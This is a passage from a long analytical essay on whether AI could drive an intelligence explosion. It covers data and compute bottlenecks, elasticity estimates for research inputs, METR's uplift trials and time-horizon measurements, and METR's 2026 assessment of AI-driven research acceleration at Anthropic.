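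But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also make the model better. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that software efficiency normally has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. To allow for retraining, they added one more doubling, which goes toward halving the length of the training run. This barely changed their results.

Training can't keep getting shorter forever, and some steps have to follow others. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much these delays would limit progress, and that it is unclear how much the workarounds can help. The objection is therefore much stronger against an explosion that takes weeks than against one that takes a year.

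### Data may run short

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

Forethought's essay on data argues that this would slow an explosion but not prevent acceleration. With better software, developers can get the same ability from less data as well as less compute, so the loop doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data. AI companies can also test their AI on the work they want it to do. Chan and colleagues similarly note that AI agents can quickly test which changes to AI software help, as they already do in mathematics and programming.

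Data quality is a harder problem than data quantity. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, or by having AI rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.

New methods create a similar difficulty. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of explanations and programs that people wrote. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and current models need far more examples than people do. AI could write the material, but this would take compute and time.

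Forethought expects both problems to slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

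This reply is weakest in assuming that the slowdown stays proportional. If good training data became harder to produce with each advance beyond human ability, the slowdown would grow, with the same effect as a lower *r*. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so AI's progress there provides less evidence about whether it can learn to choose good research projects, whose results may take months to arrive.

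### The slower loops through chips

Davidson and colleagues compare the software loop with two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it makes more of them. If software progress slowed, AI could still improve itself through the hardware loops.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
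| Software | Training new models (months) | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and making the new chips (many months) | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

The probabilities are rough judgements and leave out regulation, wars and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues are more confident about chip technology because, in the past, doubling research effort on hardware produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect smaller gains when only the amount of thinking increases, and as chips approach physical limits.

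The case for acceleration is strongest for chip production, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve their own designs, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could reduce the gain. The estimate of five orders of magnitude is based only on energy captured on Earth, and collecting all the sun's energy from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

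The loops would probably start in the order shown, with the later ones adding to the earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows. Progress later picks up again through chips, fairly slowly at first but eventually extremely fast. Compared with an explosion driven by software alone, this would give governments more time to respond and give more influence to countries that make chips or can build factories quickly.

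Growth in the chip supply has a smaller effect if AI isn't speeding it up. Eth and Davidson write that an explosion is more likely in reality than in their model, because the number of chips will probably keep growing. In the simple version of their model, steady growth in chips makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate if *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.7 and the number of chips doubling every year, software efficiency would eventually settle into doubling about every five months. That is slightly faster than the six months they estimated for human researchers in 2025.

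## The objection that research needs computing power as well as researchers

Forethought's software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, and many critics expect it to break down for that reason. AI research is largely experimental, because researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. If a company gained a million artificial researchers overnight but no new chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested on the same machines.

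Careful planning would shorten the queue for computing power. The researchers could drop weak ideas early, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Once they had removed this waste, the number of experiments they could run would limit progress, and each improvement would take more experiments as the easy discoveries ran out.

### Complements and substitutes

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists would represent this with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

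*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (human or artificial), and *F* is the research effort they produce together. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one can replace the other. Research effort is an average of compute and labour, and *σ* determines how much the scarcer of the two lowers it. The formula is a weighted version of the power mean that Fourati used to score GPT-5.

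When *σ* is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so having a lot of one helps little without more of the other. When *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, the weights are equal, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed.

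- With *σ* = 0.5, research effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98.
- With *σ* = 1, it is the square root of 100, or 10.
- With *σ* = 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| *σ* | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | Ceiling of 2 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

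There is a ceiling whenever *σ* is below 1, but it can be very high. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 when *σ* = 0.5 and 512 when *σ* = 0.9. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when AI that replaces human researchers would cause explosive growth with a fixed supply of chips. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, the condition is that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1, as in Forethought's toy model. In the Cobb–Douglas case, (1−*γ*) × *r* must exceed 1. If they are complements, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

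Even in the Cobb–Douglas case, a fixed supply of compute could greatly reduce *r*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. If *γ* is also two thirds, their estimates of *r* fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden reduced *r* by only a quarter to account for experiment compute no longer growing. A two-thirds reduction would have made their final estimate about 0.5 instead of 1.2. However, spending shares are a good guide to *γ* only if companies divide their budgets efficiently, which is hard to do when they are growing this fast.

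### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of *σ* for AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so they looked at how the companies responded to prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the response reveals *σ*:

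ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*c*) + constant

*H* is the number of human researchers, *w* is their wage, and *c* is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and *σ* = 2, the company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher as before and spends ten times as much on compute per dollar of wages. With *σ* = 0.5, it uses only about three times as much compute per researcher and spends about a third as much on it per dollar of wages.

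The data involved a good deal of guesswork. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where Whitfill and Wu could get them, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They used Epoch AI's figures for training compute and chip rental prices. They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

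Their basic version gave *σ* = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had shifted their spending towards it.

The "frontier experiments" version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It assumes that researchers need larger experiments as those models grow, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The number of experiments is

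*E* = *x* × (research compute / training compute)

where *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu assume that *x* doesn't change.

This reverses the price trend, because the largest training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, making each frontier experiment more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

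| Data or method | *σ*, compute | *σ*, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations (one company in one year) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the basic estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the threshold for a ceiling. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower estimate is also consistent with the Cobb–Douglas value of exactly 1.

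One reason to distrust the basic version is that accounting for training compute completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. The frontier version has a worse data problem. It sets research compute at a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the estimate of *σ* depends on how headcount moved with prices.

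The one-third ratio is doubtful. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which leaves about nine times as much for everything else. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with the history of the field. If the number of frontier experiments stayed constant and extra researchers added nothing, software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but there is little sign that it did. Either researchers can partly replace frontier experiments, or they have become better at learning from small experiments.

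### Results that could settle it

If a company makes its largest training run ten times bigger but keeps the same researchers and experiment compute, the frontier version predicts that it can run only a tenth as many useful experiments, while the basic version predicts no loss. Company records of which experiments led to improvements, and how large those experiments were, would help show which prediction is right.

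Researchers could also test many new methods in small models and then in successively larger ones. If the best methods at small scale are usually the best at large scale, small experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues describe the existing evidence as mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, but the transformer helps much more at large scale than at small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers who ran only small experiments might have missed them.

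Whitfill and Wu helped write the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI providing the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Questions about doubling probably wouldn't reveal much, though. In the example above, doubling labour raises research effort by 33%, 41% or 46%, depending on the elasticity, and few managers could guess that precisely. Questions about large cuts would be more informative. If a team had to work with a hundredth of its usual compute, its output would fall to about 2% with *σ* = 0.5, 10% with *σ* = 1, and 30% with *σ* = 2.

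### Davidson's replies

Before any estimates existed for AI companies, Epoch AI researchers supported the objection with an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With equal weights, this means unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about five or six times as fast. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, calls the objection one of the strongest against a software explosion but rejects most of this calculation.

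Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries carry over. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times.

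Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, possibly because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding the best way to reorganise research also requires experiments.

A more direct reply is that AI researchers could use less compute by running smaller experiments, choosing and designing them better, and stopping them earlier. Some ways of improving AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, need little compute for experiments. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work, because the objection holds only if all of them run short of compute.

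Davidson also repeats the point that better algorithms free up compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because those models benefit from the same gains.

Davidson answers that researchers may not need experiments that large. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero. The number of researchers was also growing rapidly, which may be why progress didn't slow. But that would mean labour can replace experiments, so the elasticity still wouldn't be near zero.

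Davidson also thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. That suggests an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is the weakest of the replies, because it derives the elasticity from a guess about the speed-up, which the elasticity is supposed to predict.

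Davidson expects the difference between an elasticity of 0.83 and one of 1 to matter little early in an explosion. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. That is already a big difference, although even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic.

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the pace of 2020 to 2024, that much growth would have taken about five years. His estimate doesn't contradict the 30–60% that Eth and Davidson gave for an explosion on fixed hardware, because they required only accelerating progress.

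### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, so they don't have to choose a production function. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They also assume that 15% more research effort makes software 15% more efficient. For progress to accelerate without more compute or people, each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

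Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Early in that period, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

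The 9% figure is calculated as if a gain in labour produced an equal gain in research effort. In the Cobb–Douglas case, with compute given a weight of two thirds, four times as much labour produces only about 1.6 times as much research effort, or 3% per point instead of 9%. So the size of the compute bottleneck still makes a large difference, even though this method doesn't require an estimate of *σ*.

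OpenAI's use of its own chips suggests that the bottleneck isn't severe. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Giving AI workers more of the chips would make little sense if a shortage of experiments were the only thing holding research back. But the share may have started very low, and some of the coding probably makes experiments more efficient. METR also found no visible compute bottleneck when it investigated Anthropic in 2026.

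Theory does not yet account for this objection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, identifies the computing power needed for experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves it to future research.

### Growth through the wider economy

A company that runs short of chips can buy more with the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, then use them to improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even if compute and labour are complements, the limit that compute sets on research effort rises at the same rate, so progress could continue, but only as fast as the chip supply allowed.

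On this view, AI's effect on the rest of the economy matters as much as its effect on research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the leaders of AI companies pay too much attention to research. For example, Dario Amodei listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which they count as research. According to a summary of their argument, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, research and development has accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, and much of the rest came from things like more equipment for each worker.

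Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job requires much besides reasoning, including keeping track of a long project and acting independently. By the time AI can do all of this, they expect AI to be capable of most other jobs too, and automating those would be worth far more than automating research. Technological progress also depends on the wider economy, which supplies the infrastructure and tools for experiments and puts the results to use.

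The historical figure is weak evidence about a world with AI researchers, because research effort has never grown 100-fold in a few years. The claim about timing is also doubtful, because AI research suits automation unusually well. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy. Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of AI's economic value will come from even if a software explosion happens first.

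*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) goes further and ties long-run growth to the growth of compute. In its model, AGI means knowing how to do every kind of work, including physical work by machines, given enough computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production and science as examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it.

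Restrepo shows that AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work. Until then, output depends on combining scarce human skill with compute. Once AI has taken over, each worker is worth only the compute needed to replace them, and total output is the sum of what workers and compute contribute. As compute grows, the workers' share becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

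When AI also does science, growth is faster but still tied to compute. If *g* is the growth rate of compute and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology grows at *g*/*β* and output at *g* × (1 + 1/*β*). For example, if compute grows 20% a year and *β* is 2, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. That is very fast by historical standards, but the rate stays constant. Restrepo concludes that explosive growth would require compute to explode too.

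That conclusion follows partly from Restrepo's assumptions that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling and that the growth of compute doesn't depend on how advanced the economy is. Forethought's loop works by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs, and its hardware loops work by having AI make more and better chips. Restrepo's model therefore describes growth after software has reached its limit, and a very large jump in AI's abilities could still come before then.

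## Experiments on how much AI speeds up software and AI research

Every estimate of the loop's strength depends on how much AI helps the people who use it. The most direct way to measure this is to let them use AI for some tasks but not others, and compare how long the tasks take.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomized trial from early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in projects they had worked on for years. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI, so the developers couldn't use AI only on the tasks it suited.

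Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it but felt like about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. The developers knew their large projects so well that the AI had little to add. The trial also provides little evidence about beginners or AI research. The mistaken belief about AI's effect is more relevant today, because many later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

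METR ran a follow-up with more developers. In February 2026, the new data suggested that more recent models made developers materially faster, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also concluded that the method had become unreliable and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to do work by hand that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI makes half of someone's tasks 10% faster and the other half three times as fast. If that person submits only the first half, the study would measure a gain of 10%.

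Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. For example, a developer who needs an hour for each of three tasks might finish all three in 90 minutes by running three agents at once. This halves the total time, but each task seems to have taken 50% longer.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems. All participants had the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, and eight hours of active human time to do it. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

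That is the gain from replacing one AI with a better one. Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so it can't show the total gain from using AI. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to score. But the design should keep working as people become less willing to give up AI, since it doesn't require them to.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, is for AI models working without human help. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It does not measure how long the model takes, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

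Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), another is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and a third is to write custom code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times as fast (eight hours). METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

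The next step is to run each model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The value of *β* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, but the rate is always 50% when *t* equals *h*. In 2025, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed 50% of the time, which implies a *β* of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

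These percentages average very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then.

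| Date of first estimate | Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | |

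The first three rows use the revised estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set to 228. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), which estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

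Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people tested. This is strong evidence that AI can do a good deal of the engineering in AI research, at least when someone else has defined the task and a program can score the answer.

The models do worse when the work takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts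 are hard to reconcile exactly, but the models were improving at the task and still weren't clearly good at it.

Progress is also getting harder to measure. Timing three people on a 100-hour task would mean paying for 300 hours of work, and some of them might fail. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. From May 2026, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Harder tasks help for a while, but tasks that depend heavily on judgement need experts to score them, and those experts may disagree.

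In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January forecast, a median guess that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived weeks later, and by March the guess looked much too low. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but notes that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original forecast, though it comes from harder tasks and so isn't quite the same measure.

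### Disputes over the graph

METR's graph of time horizons has become one of the most widely shared charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The tasks behind the graph are much tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and have answers that software can check.

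METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It tested how much tidiness matters by scoring its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy tasks. It is less helpful for predicting when AI will do a whole job, since even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with running a research project.

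Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. In March 2026, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still be hard to read or maintain.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* focuses on the shortage of long tasks. It accepts that the graph shows a trend over several years, but argues that the intervals are too wide to separate even GPT-4 from the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR concedes most of this and has kept adding long tasks. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling rate. So the graph is poor evidence that one company has overtaken another, or that progress sped up in a particular quarter.

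A deeper objection is that capability has no natural scale. Even when it is measured in hours, nothing guarantees that going from one minute to two is as big an advance as going from 20 hours to 40, or that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can take over. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

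METR's answer is partly that each of its tasks is a single piece of work. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them separately. It also found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Neither point shows that hours measure usefulness. The horizon is most useful for consistently comparing models on one kind of work, and any single doubling time is only a rough estimate.

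### Results from work inside the companies

Companies can observe how AI affects their own research, which is closer to the evidence the argument about copies needs, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress.

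Its November figures were less encouraging. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. The September claim can still be true, because an intern that sometimes finishes a three-day task under supervision may often fail at a three-hour task alone.

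Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon (the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time) extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR hadn't measured the same models directly, so the comparison relies on estimates from a general index of AI ability.

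Part of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, about the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half the time. The match may be a coincidence, since the ratio comes from a small sample, and even a factor of 18 isn't large enough to explain Naam's factors of 33 and 41. Real research tasks are probably harder for AI in other ways too.

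### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published in May, METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and cited its own earlier evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

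METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning because it concentrated on whether AI could automate research completely, when AI could speed up research a great deal before that. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any public report of full automation.

Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate of the loop. If employees overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold. But there is no good reason to expect the same error, because the people and the question were different and the models were much better.

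### Eight times as much code

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this might imply for labour uplift, the equivalent increase in researchers' own working speed.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and AI helps only with the coding. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of about 2.8 times.

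The uplift barely depends on how well extra code can replace other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra code is worth little, so researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times faster. Coding would then take up just 17% of their time, leaving more hours for other work, and the uplift would be 2.7. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend more of their time coding, at only about five times the old speed, and the uplift would be 2.9.

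The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value.

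Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa cites a rough rule that, if the supply of compute doesn't change, research speeds up by the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. The table applies the square root and then this rule to each assumption about the code.

| Assumption about the extra code | Increase in useful code | Labour uplift | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
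| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa thinks the labour uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would make every figure in the last two columns too low. All three rows are still compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by well under a factor of two.

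Better records could narrow the range, particularly records of how researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they end up using. Outsiders rarely see such information, but METR examined non-public evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

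## METR's 2026 investigation of research speed at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that by the end of the investigation AI was probably the main reason.

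### Access and redactions

METR called its access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic shared measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI helped, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

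METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

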